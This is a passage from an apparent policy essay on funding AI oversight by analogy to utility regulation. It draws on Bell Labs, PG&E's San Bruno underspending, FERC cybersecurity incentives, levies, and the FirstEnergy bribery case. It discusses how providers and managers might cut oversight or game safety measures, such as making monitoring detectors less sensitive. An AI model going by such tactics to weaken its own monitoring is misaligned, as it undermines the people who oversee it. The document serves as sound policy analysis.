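Bell began sharing the transistor while the suit was still pending. Late in 1951 it offered licences at $25,000 each and invited the buyers to a symposium to learn the technology, according to PBS (1999). The head of Bell Laboratories wanted to show that the company shared its inventions, and expected AT&T to benefit from other laboratories' improvements.

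Giving away its patents did fairly little harm to Bell's research. The company built on its earlier patents somewhat less than before and concentrated more on telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues think the harm was small because Bell was a regulated monopoly. It could still recover its research costs from telephone customers, whereas a competitive company might have cut its research after losing its patents.

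This is probably the most encouraging part of Bell's history for AI oversight. A regulator could require a developer protected from competition to share its monitoring and testing methods with everyone, and the developer could still afford to invent more. But it would also have to let other companies use those methods on the models it develops, or it might control the market for oversight much as Bell controlled the market for telephones.

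### How MCI undercut the subsidy

The arrangement began to fail when the FCC let a competitor sell long-distance service. In 1969 it allowed MCI, a small company, to build a microwave radio link between Chicago and St. Louis and sell private lines to businesses that wanted to connect their offices. AT&T based its long-distance prices on national averages, so it charged well above cost on busy routes between large cities. MCI could charge less on those routes and leave the unprofitable ones to AT&T.

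In the mid-1970s MCI also began offering ordinary long-distance calls. The FCC tried to stop it, but a federal appeals court ruled for MCI in 1977. At first, MCI paid local companies much less toward the cost of their lines than AT&T's long-distance business did.

In the earlier example, each customer's line cost $20 a month, and long-distance calls covered $6 of that. Suppose the average customer makes 30 long-distance calls a month, and each costs 20 cents to carry and sells for 40 cents. The 20-cent difference on 30 calls provides the $6.

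Now a rival offers the same call for 30 cents and contributes nothing to the cost of the line. If it takes a third of the calls, the support for local service falls from $6 to $4. The telephone company can raise the local bill from $14 to $16. Or it can raise the price of its remaining long-distance calls to 50 cents, which widens the rival's price advantage.

The rival doesn't have to be more efficient than the telephone company. It would make a profit even if each call cost it 25 cents to carry, because the telephone company's price includes money for something besides carrying calls. In the same way, rivals could undercut any price that includes money for oversight.

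In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. It charged them with using the telephone monopoly to hold back competitors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (1984). Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit* reported that people expected the case to last at least ten years.

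AT&T settled in January 1982 and agreed to give up its local companies, which became seven independent regional companies at the start of 1984. It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories. The FCC replaced much of the old subsidy with a fixed monthly charge on telephone customers and fees that every long-distance company paid for using local lines. Competing companies could therefore still support local service, as long as the regulator made all of them pay.

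### Research and reliability after the breakup

The licence fee ended with the breakup, and AT&T had to pay for research from the revenues of businesses that faced competition. The company told the Senate that it didn't intend to cut back on basic research. The economist William Nordhaus, whom the Office of Technology Assessment cites, expected AT&T to behave more like an ordinary equipment manufacturer and put more of its money into products it could sell.

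The agency was less worried. It pointed out that companies' research spending as a share of sales stops rising once they reach a certain size, and that AT&T was still far above that size. Studies of whether monopolies innovate more than competitive companies had produced mixed results. The agency found no convincing theory or evidence that AT&T would innovate less, but it admitted that economists had studied innovation in general much more than basic research. It was writing a year after the breakup, so its conclusion was a forecast.

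The regional companies set up their own laboratory, Bellcore, and nearly half its technical staff came from Bell Laboratories. All seven companies contributed to a core programme, but each could limit its spending on other projects that didn't benefit it. The companies were also starting to compete with one another, and state commissions could still refuse to let them charge customers for research.

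In the long run, the pessimists seem to have been right about basic research at Bell Laboratories. In 1996 AT&T spun off most of the laboratory, along with its equipment business, as Lucent. A later owner, Alcatel-Lucent, withdrew from basic physics in 2008. The breakup was probably only part of the reason, since the telecommunications industry also slumped severely after 2000. The decline of one laboratory doesn't mean the country did less research overall, because other companies could now sell equipment to the regional companies.

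The evidence on reliability, including Noam's figures on telephone service in the late 1980s, is also mixed. In January 1990 a software fault disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours. A similar fault could have happened under the old monopoly, and customers of other long-distance companies could still make calls during the outage.

### Who chose the work

AT&T and Bell Laboratories decided how to spend the research money. The local companies collected it from customers but, as one of the California accountants pointed out, didn't have the final say over the budget. State regulators became involved later and could only decide how much of the research cost customers should pay.

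Managers mostly chose work that also helped the Bell System. Pacific Telephone gave the California Public Utilities Commission a long list of useful projects, including ways to remove water from underground cables, detect fraud, and reduce repair reports that ended with no fault found. All of these saved the company money. Even the basic research had a business purpose, because the Bell System was so large that it could expect to use many of the discoveries somewhere.

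A sheltered AI developer would probably make similar choices. It might spend generously on preventing mistakes that annoy customers and on monitoring that also makes its models more useful. It would have less reason to pay for tests that might delay a release, or for reviewers who could order the company to halt a training run. The Bell System never had to pay for anything comparable, because better telephones didn't threaten its main business.

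California's test for protecting customers could make this worse. The commission allowed an expense only if it directly and primarily benefited them. Under that test, a regulator might accept the cost of making an AI model more dependable but reject the cost of checking that it wouldn't attack a stranger's computers. Paying for that kind of oversight would require a different test and someone outside the company with the authority to choose the work.

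## Making sure money collected for oversight is spent on it

A regulator that lets a company charge customers for safety still has to make sure the company spends the money on safety. The case of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California gas and electricity utility, shows how hard that can be. In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. State-ordered audits later concluded that PG&E had spent less on its pipes than it had collected from customers for them, while earning more than its allowed return.

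### What PG&E did with the money

In the mid-1980s PG&E's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), approved a plan to replace 2,467 miles of ageing gas pipe over about two decades. PG&E replaced roughly 24 miles of large transmission pipe a year until 2000. It then moved the remaining 212 miles into a cheaper "risk management" programme and replaced about four miles a year, according to *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (Morris, Foss and Reiger, 2013), the commission safety staff's case against PG&E. Line 132, which exploded, was part of the backlog. These mileages are uncertain because PG&E couldn't tell from its records how many miles it had replaced between 1998 and 2010, according to the consultancy Overland's (2012) correction to its transmission audit.

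Well before the explosion, between 1987 and 1999, PG&E spent $183 million less on the replacement programme than the commission had authorised, according to IBTimes' *PG&E $183 million of unspent funds approved for pipeline fixes remains unaccounted*. The commission thought PG&E had probably used the money for other operations or kept it as earnings, but couldn't confirm either. In 1992, the commission approved PG&E's full request despite a consumer advocate's complaint about unspent funds, and wrote that it fervently hoped the company would spend the whole sum on replacing pipes, according to Morris and colleagues.

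The 2012 audit covered transmission, the large pipes that carry gas across the state, while the 2013 audit covered distribution, the small pipes that run to homes. The main figures from the 2012 audit appear in press reports included in Clanon (2012), an email exchange between the commission's executive director and PG&E. Van Derbeken's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds* and AP's *Audit* report the findings of the 2013 audit.

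| | Transmission | Distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised but not spent | $39.3 million on operations and maintenance and $95.4 million on capital, since 1997 | More than $50 million, 1999–2010 |
| Collected beyond what the commission had authorised | $430 million, 1999–2010 | $202 million, 2003–2010 |
| Return on equity | 14.3%, against 11.2% authorised, 1997–2010 (from later testimony) | 12.7%, against 11.3% authorised, 2003–2010 |

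The distribution surplus includes some of the unspent safety money, so the first two rows shouldn't be added together.

Overland couldn't trace exactly where the money went in either case. It concluded that PG&E had used the transmission surplus for "general corporate purposes". Commission staff pointed out that PG&E spent $56 million a year on incentive pay for executives and directors in the three years before the explosion. In 2015 the commission's president, Michael Picker, told state senators that PG&E had in some cases diverted safety money to executive pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds for safety went to utility execs’ pay instead, PUC president says*. PG&E replied that it had spent more on gas safety than its regulators had provided for, even before the explosion.

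Some of PG&E's cuts are easier to trace than the money. In 2007 it won approval to spend $5 million replacing a high-risk section of pipe north of the blast site. It never did the work, and in 2010 it asked for another $5 million for the same job. Between 1998 and 2010 it cut its unionised transmission maintenance workforce from a peak of 302 to 220. It also reduced its use of "smart pigs", devices that travel through a pipe to detect damage, from an average of 125 miles a year in 2005–2008 to 26 miles in 2009 and 2010. PG&E's engineers had written that they strongly preferred to use smart pigs on the higher-stress pipes, but that this was "not financially viable at current funding rates".

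Underspending was probably only part of the reason for the explosion. Federal investigators blamed a badly welded section of pipe from 1956 and an inspection programme that had failed to find it. The commission found that PG&E hadn't used an inspection method capable of detecting bad seams. With a larger budget, it might have used one. But PG&E had also lost track of what kind of pipe it had buried, so it might have spent extra money in the wrong places.

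### Why nobody could agree on the sum

In a statement published on the day the transmission audit came out, PG&E's president accepted that the company's past gas operations "were not what they should have been" (PG&E, 2012). But PG&E disputed that it had underspent. Gary Harpster, the commission staff's expert, calculated that PG&E had spent $156.5 million less on gas transmission than the commission had authorised between 1997 and 2010. PG&E's expert witness, Matthew O'Loughlin, calculated that it had spent $304 million more. The consultancy Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, a summary of work for the same investigation, also reports that spending equalled or exceeded the authorised amounts.

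The experts mostly agreed on what PG&E had spent. They disagreed about what the commission had authorised, because PG&E and its customers had negotiated a series of settlements that usually fixed total revenue without saying how much was for maintenance or new pipe. The gap was widest for capital spending in 2008–2010, when PG&E actually spent $610 million:

| Method | Estimate of what the commission had authorised | Actual spending compared with the estimate |
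| --- | --- | --- |
| O'Loughlin, working back from settlement revenue | $335 million | $275 million over |
| PG&E's own method, based on its budgets | $616 million | Slightly under |
| Harpster, using forecasts PG&E had filed | $662 million | $52 million under |

The middle row is weak evidence for either side, since a company tends to spend about what it has budgeted. The strongest evidence comes from 2004, the only year for which the commission had explicitly stated the amounts. Both experts agreed that PG&E had spent about $70 million less than it was supposed to.

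They also agreed that gas transmission had earned more than $400 million above PG&E's authorised return over the 14 years. O'Loughlin argued that this was weak evidence of PG&E's attitude to safety, because the company set budgets across all its businesses and others had earned less. That is a fair point about the company's overall profit, but it doesn't help a customer who paid for gas pipes, and O'Loughlin couldn't say where the surplus had gone either.

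A regulator of AI providers could avoid much of this argument by stating in each rate case how much of the revenue is for oversight. Settlements would make that harder, because the parties often find it easier to agree on a total than on what the money is for.

### The penalty

In CPUC (2015), the commission set out $1.6 billion in penalties for 2,425 violations, one of which was continually cutting safety budgets from January 2008 until the explosion. PG&E's shareholders had to pay for the following:

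| Penalty | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Future work on pipeline safety | $850 million |
| Refund to gas customers | $400 million |
| Fine paid to the state | $300 million |
| More than 75 other safety measures | About $50 million |

Most of the $850 million was for capital investment that PG&E couldn't add to its rate base, so the company would earn no return on it. The commission adopted the penalties in April 2015. Picker wrote that a larger fine would have raised costs for customers, according to Insurance Journal (2015).

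The penalty was several times larger than the disputed underspending, so it may deter other utilities. But it came almost five years after the explosion, and the commission might never have imposed it if the pipe had held. Commission staff acknowledged in 2012 that PG&E had been allowed to spend less than its authorised amount, and that the commission was "generally precluded from asking for the money back". An AI provider that expected to avoid a disaster could therefore expect to keep whatever it saved on oversight, unless the regulator arranged in advance to recover the money.

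### Balancing accounts

A balancing account is a ledger that compares the money a company collects for a purpose with the money the company spends on that purpose. At the end of the year the company returns any surplus to customers through lower prices, or collects any shortfall through higher ones.

The invented AI provider charges customers an extra $0.5 billion a year for oversight staff. Without a balancing account, its profit depends on how much it spends on them until the next rate case. With one, its profit stays the same, ignoring interest:

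| Spending on the extra staff | Profit without the account | Profit with the account | Change in next year's charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.35 billion | $2.15 billion | $2 billion | $0.15 billion lower |
| $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | None |
| $0.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $2 billion | $0.2 billion higher |

The account therefore removes the profit from cutting staff between rate cases. It also lets the provider respond to a new danger without waiting for a new case or losing money. A regulator worried about waste could use a one-way account, which returns unspent money but doesn't cover overspending. In the last row, that would leave the provider $0.2 billion worse off, so it might hesitate to hire people when it needed them. A two-way account with a check for obvious waste is probably better for oversight.

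The account has to cover all the oversight staff, including those the provider already employs at a cost of $1 billion. If it covered only the extra $0.5 billion, the provider could move existing reviewers who earn a total of $0.2 billion into the new account and leave their old jobs empty. The ledger would show that the provider had spent every dollar, but customers would get $0.2 billion less oversight than they were paying for, and the provider would make $0.2 billion more profit.

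Removing the profit from cutting oversight also doesn't give managers a reason to spend money on it. If reviewers keep delaying profitable releases, a provider might willingly cut their jobs and return the money for their wages to customers.

### Spending floors and public accounts

A spending floor deals with that problem by requiring the company to spend at least a certain amount. The CPUC tried a mild version in 2007, when it approved a large increase for replacing PG&E's distribution pipes on condition that PG&E spend all of it on that programme. If PG&E fell short, it had to explain why, but only in its next rate case three years later, and the commission might refuse to let it recover some costs.

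A spending floor of $1.5 billion would stop the invented provider from quietly cutting its oversight staff. But the provider could meet the floor by hiring inexperienced reviewers, labeling ordinary customer support as oversight, or spending leftover money on consultants at the end of the year. The regulator would need to define oversight and have someone check that the spending fits the definition.

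After penalizing PG&E, California had to make sure the company spent $850 million of its shareholders' money on pipeline work. The California Public Utilities Commission ordered PG&E to set up a separate account and provide detailed accounting, according to a later PG&E filing. The commission also had to decide which projects counted as "safety related" and how to divide the money between capital and expenses. It settled the list of projects in December 2016, 20 months after imposing the penalty. A delay that long may be acceptable for pipes that last 50 years, but a list of approved AI tests could be out of date before the regulator finished it.

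Minimum requirements may work better when they specify work instead of spending. Under its old plan, PG&E would have replaced about 15 miles of transmission pipe a year, or 165 miles from 2000 through 2010. According to Morris and colleagues, it replaced 25. An AI regulator could similarly require a set number of independent tests before each release, or of trained people on call at night. The regulator would still need reliable records. At PG&E, a 2011 internal audit of the distribution system found no record of repairs for 5% of leak reports.

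California also made it easier for outsiders to notice when utilities hadn't spent money as intended. A 2011 law requires utilities to account for underspending. From 2016, CPUC staff had to report how each large energy utility had spent its safety funding, so that everyone in the next rate case could see the figures. These reports are cheap and probably worth having, but they appear after the company has already cut the work.

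### Executive pay tied to safety

Managers might protect oversight budgets if their pay depended on safety. But it is hard to choose a safety measure that managers can't improve by not looking for problems.

Until 2007, PG&E managers received bonuses if their crews reported fewer leaks in the distribution system. After the bonuses ended, PG&E had to reinspect the whole system, and the average number of high-priority leaks crews reported each year rose nearly tenfold. Some of the increase may have come from the extra inspections, but the bonuses had given managers a reason to keep leak reports low.

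PG&E submitted a table of its main performance measures for its 2011 rate case. The only safety measure in it was the rate of recordable injuries among employees. An independent panel that reviewed the San Bruno explosion found that management had concentrated on its workers' safety and given less attention to the public's.

An AI provider could easily repeat both mistakes. A bonus for fewer monitoring alerts would encourage managers to make the detectors less sensitive, and a bonus for fewer customer complaints would not reflect harm to people who aren't customers, such as those whose computers a model might break into. A better measure might be the share of planted problems that the oversight staff catch. Outside testers would have to plant the problems without telling the managers, and the regulator would have to make sure they resembled real ones.

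Other bonuses can also outweigh a safety bonus. If an executive would lose $1 million for a safety failure but gain $5 million from releasing a model on time, the safety bonus probably won't change the executive's behavior much.

### Treating wages as capital

A regulatory asset is an expense that the regulator lets a company record as if it were capital. The company recovers the money over several years and usually earns a return on the part it hasn't yet recovered. Treating oversight expenses this way would give the provider the same financial reason to hire a reviewer as to buy a monitoring chip.

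Suppose the invented provider spends its extra $0.5 billion on staff every year and recovers each year's wages over five years. Its allowed return is still 10% and its cost of capital 8%. The amounts below are in millions of dollars:

| Year | Unrecovered wages at start, including the new year's | Wages recovered | Return at 10% | Customers pay | Return above cost of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
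| 1 | 500 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 10 |
| 2 | 900 | 200 | 90 | 290 | 18 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 300 | 120 | 420 | 24 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 400 | 140 | 540 | 28 |
| 5 and after | 1,500 | 500 | 150 | 650 | 30 |

Customers pay much less at first, which might make the plan popular with a commission that dislikes raising prices. From the fifth year, they pay $650 million a year for staff who cost $500 million. Shareholders earn $30 million a year from employing these staff, whereas before they earned nothing from it.

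The provider would also have less reason to cut staff between rate cases, as long as the regulator let it record only wages it had paid. If it dismissed the staff, it would lose the return on their wages and gain nothing from customers. But if the regulator based prices on forecast wages, the provider could cut staff and keep the difference between forecast and actual wages, just as it could with ordinary expenses. A regulatory asset therefore still needs a balancing account or some other check on actual spending.

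It also puts investors at risk. By the fifth year, they are waiting to recover $1.5 billion of wages, and their only security is the regulator's promise that customers will pay. The provider can't sell old safety reviews the way a power company can sell a spare transformer. If a rival took the provider's customers, investors could lose much of their money, so they would want a higher return unless they trusted the franchise to last.

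### Order 893

American energy regulators tried this approach with cybersecurity. Like AI oversight, cybersecurity has benefits well beyond the company that pays for it, because an attack on one electricity company can cause trouble across the grid.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which sets rates for interstate electricity transmission, already had mandatory cybersecurity rules. But a new rule can take many months to develop, and companies may not have to follow it for months or years after that, according to FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives Policy White Paper* (2020). The agency's staff therefore suggested rewarding companies that did more than the rules required. In 2021 Congress told FERC to create such a reward.

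FERC proposed two incentives for cybersecurity investment but kept only one in its final rule, *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (Order 893, 2023). The one it dropped would have added two percentage points to a utility's return on equity for qualifying investments. The one it kept lets a utility treat cybersecurity expenses as a regulatory asset, recovering them over up to five years with a return. These expenses can include staff, training and network monitoring as well as software.

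To earn the reward, spending has to be voluntary and materially improve security. The reward stops if the spending later becomes compulsory, according to FERC's summary of the rule. For most investments it lasts no more than five years, although a utility can keep claiming it for membership of a programme that shares information about threats. FERC won't normally reward a utility for work it was already doing, but makes an exception for these programmes.

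No utility had applied by September 2024, over a year after the rule took effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024). The law firm thought the main reason was that the reward was too small. Most projects would cost only a few million dollars, while applying required a complex filing that opponents could challenge. FERC had also approved only two kinds of spending in advance and excluded companies that sell power at market prices.

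The arithmetic supports the law firm's explanation. Suppose a utility with the invented provider's finances spends $3 million on cybersecurity staff for one year and recovers it over five. It earns $900,000 in returns, but $720,000 of that only covers its cost of capital. Legal fees could easily use up the remaining $180,000. The two-point bonus that FERC dropped wouldn't have helped much. It would have been worth about $90,000 in total on $3 million of equipment that lasted five years, if shareholders had supplied half the money.

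Many utilities could also already recover cybersecurity wages. FERC's 2020 paper notes that companies whose rates adjust by formula pass these costs on to customers automatically. Order 893 offered these companies a small profit on money they would have recovered anyway.

This suggests that a small financial reward may not produce better oversight, but a larger one still could. The hypothetical provider would earn $30 million a year on its $0.5 billion of staff, enough to pay many lawyers to prepare applications. A regulator could simplify applications by approving broad categories of oversight in advance, but it would then risk paying a return on work the provider would have done anyway.

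The rule that ends the reward when spending becomes compulsory makes sense for customers, who shouldn't have to pay extra for a company to obey the law. But it also gives a company earning the reward a reason to oppose making good practices compulsory. For AI oversight, a regulator might do better to keep the reward for a fixed period after a practice becomes compulsory.

### Moving the money out of the company

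All these remedies leave the money with the company and try to control how the company spends it. A regulator can instead charge every firm in the industry a compulsory levy and give the money to a separate body, which would have prevented PG&E from spending it on its own executives.

California did a little of this after San Bruno. The City of San Bruno and others wanted an independent monitor of PG&E. The commission refused, but authorised $30 million to reimburse experts for its own safety staff, on top of an earlier $15 million (CPUC 2016, a later decision about a different PG&E case). Because these experts worked for the regulator, PG&E couldn't save money by dismissing them.

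A government can collect a levy from competing companies without creating a monopoly. If five AI developers each had $15 billion in annual revenue, a 1% levy on that revenue would raise $750 million a year. A business that spends $30,000 a year on AI would pay up to $300 more, and it couldn't avoid the charge by switching to another of the five. After the Bell System's breakup, telephone regulators similarly made every long-distance company pay toward local lines.

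The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget through such charges on the companies it regulates. Each operating reactor's owner pays an annual fee, recently more than $5 million, and companies also pay by the hour for much of the agency's work on their licences. The owner owes the annual fee whether it sells power at regulated prices or in a competitive market, so the agency kept its income when utilities sold their reactors to competitive companies. Congress still decides how much the agency may spend, so the fees don't guarantee a large enough staff.

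The electricity grid has a similar arrangement. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes reliability standards, including those for cybersecurity, and can enforce them once FERC has approved them. Electricity users fund the corporation through charges that FERC reviews and that mostly depend on how much power they use. Utilities must do the security work themselves, and federal law lets them recover the reasonable cost of complying through their ordinary prices.

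Companies sometimes set up a shared body on their own. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, within a year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It collects dues from its members and sends teams of experienced operators to inspect and grade each plant. The grades affect what owners pay for insurance. The operators had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

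But the institute couldn't make a stubborn member improve. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. The institute then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. The owner seems to have taken the institute's criticism much more seriously once the government had closed the plant. AI developers could set up an institute to inspect one another, but it would probably need the backing of a regulator with similar powers.

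Shared research is harder to sustain. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities founded in the early 1970s, relied on voluntary contributions that members could usually recover from their customers. The Gas Research Institute relied mainly on a surcharge on gas carried by interstate pipelines. Both struggled when their industries opened to competition in the 1990s. Electricity companies cut their contributions and preferred research that helped them against rivals. Gas companies had trouble collecting the surcharge from customers who could find cheaper supplies elsewhere, and federal regulators agreed to phase it out by 2004.

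Voluntary contributions fell because companies could benefit from the research without paying for it. If ten companies each pay $10 million for $100 million of research, a company that leaves saves $10 million but can still learn from most of the results. A compulsory levy prevents this only if it covers every company that competes for the same customers. An AI levy would have the same weakness if customers could switch to a foreign developer or run a free model on their own computers.

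A levy also suits some kinds of oversight better than others. An outside body could test models before release, investigate accidents and employ people with the legal power to halt a training run. It couldn't easily run the isolated networks inside a developer's data centres or watch every output as the model produced it. The government could use levy money to reimburse developers for that work, but it would then need the same definitions and checks that a balancing account requires.

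### Who pays under the new state AI laws

American states are beginning to make similar choices for frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, appears to use a levy. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and can charge large developers for its running costs. That money would pay for officials who read the developers' safety plans and incident reports, but not for the reviewers, monitoring and secure networks inside the companies.

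Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If developers hire and pay the auditors themselves, as companies usually do for financial audits, the cost will fall on every large developer and none will gain an advantage by refusing. But an auditor who wants next year's contract may hesitate to write a damning report. The state could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditors and paying them from a levy.

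## What regulators cannot see, and how utilities influence them

Balancing accounts, spending floors and audits work only if the regulator is able and willing to tell good oversight from bad. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, explain that a utility knows its business better than the regulator does because it has more resources, controls production daily and deals directly with customers. If the regulator allows the utility too much money, customers overpay, but allowing too little may mean the service isn't provided at all.

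### Paying a company whose costs are secret

Suppose a regulator wants the invented AI provider to test a new model before release. Ten core tests are worth $20 million each to the public, and four extra tests are worth $7 million each. A test costs the provider either $4 million or $6 million. The provider knows which, but the regulator thinks the two are equally likely.

All 14 tests are worth buying at either cost. The regulator could make any of these offers:

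| Offer | If a test costs $4 million | If a test costs $6 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 tests for $84 million | 14 tests, $28 million profit | 14 tests, no profit |
| 14 tests for $56 million | 14 tests, no profit | Provider refuses, no tests |
| Either 14 tests for $76 million or 10 for $60 million | 14 tests, $20 million profit | 10 tests, no profit |

The first offer overpays a low-cost provider, and the second could result in no tests. The third is a compromise that lets the provider choose between two packages. A low-cost provider would make $20 million from either, so a small extra payment is enough to make it choose all 14 tests. A high-cost provider would lose $8 million on the 14-test package, so it chooses the smaller one.

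Compared with the first offer, the third saves customers $8 million if costs are low. If costs are high, the public loses four tests, each worth $1 million more than it would have cost. The average saving is therefore $4 million, and the average loss is $2 million.

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, solved the general version of this problem. In their model, the regulator bases prices and subsidies on the costs the company reports. The company keeps some profit if its costs are low and supplies less than the ideal amount if they are high. How far the regulator should cut supply depends on how much it minds paying profit to shareholders. In the example, a regulator who values a dollar of profit at more than 50 cents should pay for all 14 tests.

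It should also do so if the extra tests are valuable enough. If they too were worth $20 million each, giving them up would cost the public $56 million if costs were high and save it $8 million if costs were low. When oversight might prevent a disaster, overpaying for it is probably better than giving up the extra tests.

### Effort that doesn't appear in the accounts

In 1986 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied a regulator who can check what a company spent but not whether its managers tried to spend less. Suppose a year's testing costs $80 million if the job is easy and $100 million if it is hard, and only the provider knows which it is. Careful management would save $10 million either way, but managers would want to be paid $5 million for the extra effort.

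| Contract | Customers pay for an easy job | Customers pay for a hard job | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed price that covers either job | $95 million | $95 million | $95 million |
| Repayment of actual costs | $80 million | $100 million | $90 million |
| Provider chooses $75 million fixed or repayment | $75 million | $100 million | $87.5 million |

The fixed price encourages careful management but gives the provider $20 million of profit when the job is easy. Reimbursing the provider's costs leaves it no profit and no reason to save. Letting the provider choose works better than either, because only a provider with an easy job will accept $75 million. In Laffont and Tirole's full model, a company with a hard job usually bears part of any overspending, and a company with an easy one keeps some profit. Britain's energy regulator began offering electricity distributors such a menu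 in the mid-2000s.

A fixed price for oversight has the same drawback as a price cap, because the provider can save money by testing less carefully. A regulator who can't judge the tests should probably reimburse their actual cost and accept some waste.

### Why oversight is harder to judge than a power line

A commission can check whether a power line exists and count how often it fails. The main result of good AI oversight is that accidents don't happen, but years can also pass without an accident under bad oversight.

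Suppose good oversight reduces the chance of a serious accident from 10% a year to 5%. A provider then has a 77% chance of going five years without one if its oversight is good, and a 59% chance if it is poor. A regulator that starts out 50% confident that the oversight is good should be only 57% confident after five years without a serious accident. The regulator would learn more from near misses and planted problems, but the provider controls most of the records of near misses.

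The provider also employs many of the people who could interpret those records. Electricity regulators already have this problem, even though the technology they oversee is much older. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leveling the Analytical Playing Field for State Regulators* (2026) warns that too few people with the right expertise work outside the utilities and their consultants. In AI, often only the developer's staff have used the most capable models, so even an excellent outside expert starts out knowing less about them.

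### Regulatory capture

A regulator with full information might still favor the firms it regulates over the public, a problem known as regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want. Governments can give a company benefits that are hard to win by competing, such as subsidies, higher prices and a ban on new rivals. The company can offer politicians votes and money in return.

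Each customer loses too little to fight hard against a decision that favors the utility. If a decision gives a utility $100 million a year at the expense of two million households, each household pays $50 a year. The utility can afford a team of lobbyists, while few households would spend even an afternoon opposing the decision. Stigler's evidence included American truck weight limits in the 1930s, which tended to be looser in states where farmers owned many trucks.

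Utilities can also influence regulators through the "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate. An official who hopes for a job at a utility may avoid antagonizing it. But banning such moves would shrink the already small supply of experts and exclude former insiders, who may know where a company hides its costs. An AI regulator would face the same choice with even fewer experts available.

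### Ohio's House Bill 6

The Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy admitted paying both the politician who controlled the legislation it wanted and the official who was about to become its chief regulator. The details come mainly from facts it accepted in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *FirstEnergy deferred prosecution agreement* (2021).

By 2016 FirstEnergy's power-generation business was losing hundreds of millions of dollars, largely because of its nuclear subsidiary. The company wanted Ohio's customers to help pay for the subsidiary's two nuclear plants in the state. From 2017 to March 2020, it and the subsidiary paid more than $59 million to Generation Now, a non-profit group that Larry Householder, a state representative, secretly controlled. Such groups did not have to disclose their donors. The money helped Householder's allies win seats in the Ohio House, and they helped elect him Speaker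 in January 2019.

Householder then pushed through House Bill 6, which became law that July and promised the nuclear plants more than $1 billion. Another provision guaranteed FirstEnergy's local utilities the same revenue they had collected from homes and businesses in 2018, a year of high electricity sales. When opponents tried to force a referendum on the law, the group spent $38 million on what the authorities called a dirty-tricks campaign to stop them, according to Fortune (2024).

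The payments to the regulator, Sam Randazzo, began earlier, when he was a lawyer for a group of large industrial electricity users that often opposed FirstEnergy before the state's utility commission. He also owned two companies with FirstEnergy consulting contracts. FirstEnergy admitted that it increased the payments in 2015 in exchange for the industrial group dropping its opposition to a settlement. The company had quietly bought off one of the opponents that a rate case depends on to challenge its figures.

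FirstEnergy paid Randazzo's companies more than $22 million in all. The last $4.3 million arrived on January 2, 2019, a month before the governor chose Randazzo to chair the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO). FirstEnergy admitted making this payment in return for official favours. Later that year, the commission cancelled a requirement for the company's utilities to file a new rate case in 2024. FirstEnergy had expected that case to reduce its revenue.

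Federal prosecutors brought charges in 2020. A jury convicted Householder and the lobbyist Matt Borges in 2023, and the judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison and Borges to five. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear their appeals in April 2026, as Kowalski reports in *Supreme Court won’t hear appeal in Ohio utility bribery case*. Randazzo resigned in November 2020 and died before standing trial.

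The state trial of former FirstEnergy executives Charles Jones and Michael Dowling ended in March 2026 because the jury couldn't agree on a verdict. A grand jury indicted them again in June (ABC News, *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme*, 2026). Both deny wrongdoing, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (2026).

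FirstEnergy paid a $230 million federal penalty, half of which went to a programme that helps Ohioans with their utility bills, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*. Legislators repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021, but Kowalski estimates that the law still cost customers about half a billion dollars. Part of that money subsidised two coal plants from the 1950s, and Ohio didn't end those subsidies until 2025.

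The state commission did not impose its own penalties until November 2025, when it ordered FirstEnergy's utilities to pay $250.7 million (PUCO, 2025). Most of that was a refund of three times what the company had spent on House Bill 6. The commission also found that the utilities had used customers' money to subsidise the generation business, and that they couldn't show they had spent a special grid-modernisation charge on that work. PG&E's missing pipeline money was therefore not unique. The grid charge had raised about $460 million, and challengers wanted all of it back, according to News From The States.

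A settlement replaced those orders in January 2026. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *OCC Settlement Secures $280 million in Restitution for FirstEnergy Consumers* (2026) values it at about $280 million.

Criminal bribery on this scale is rare, so the Ohio case doesn't show how most commissions behave. But FirstEnergy spent only $60 million to win a subsidy worth more than $1 billion, and any company whose profits depend on a few official decisions has a similar temptation. An AI provider sheltered from competition could have far more at stake than FirstEnergy did.

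### Regulators who push back

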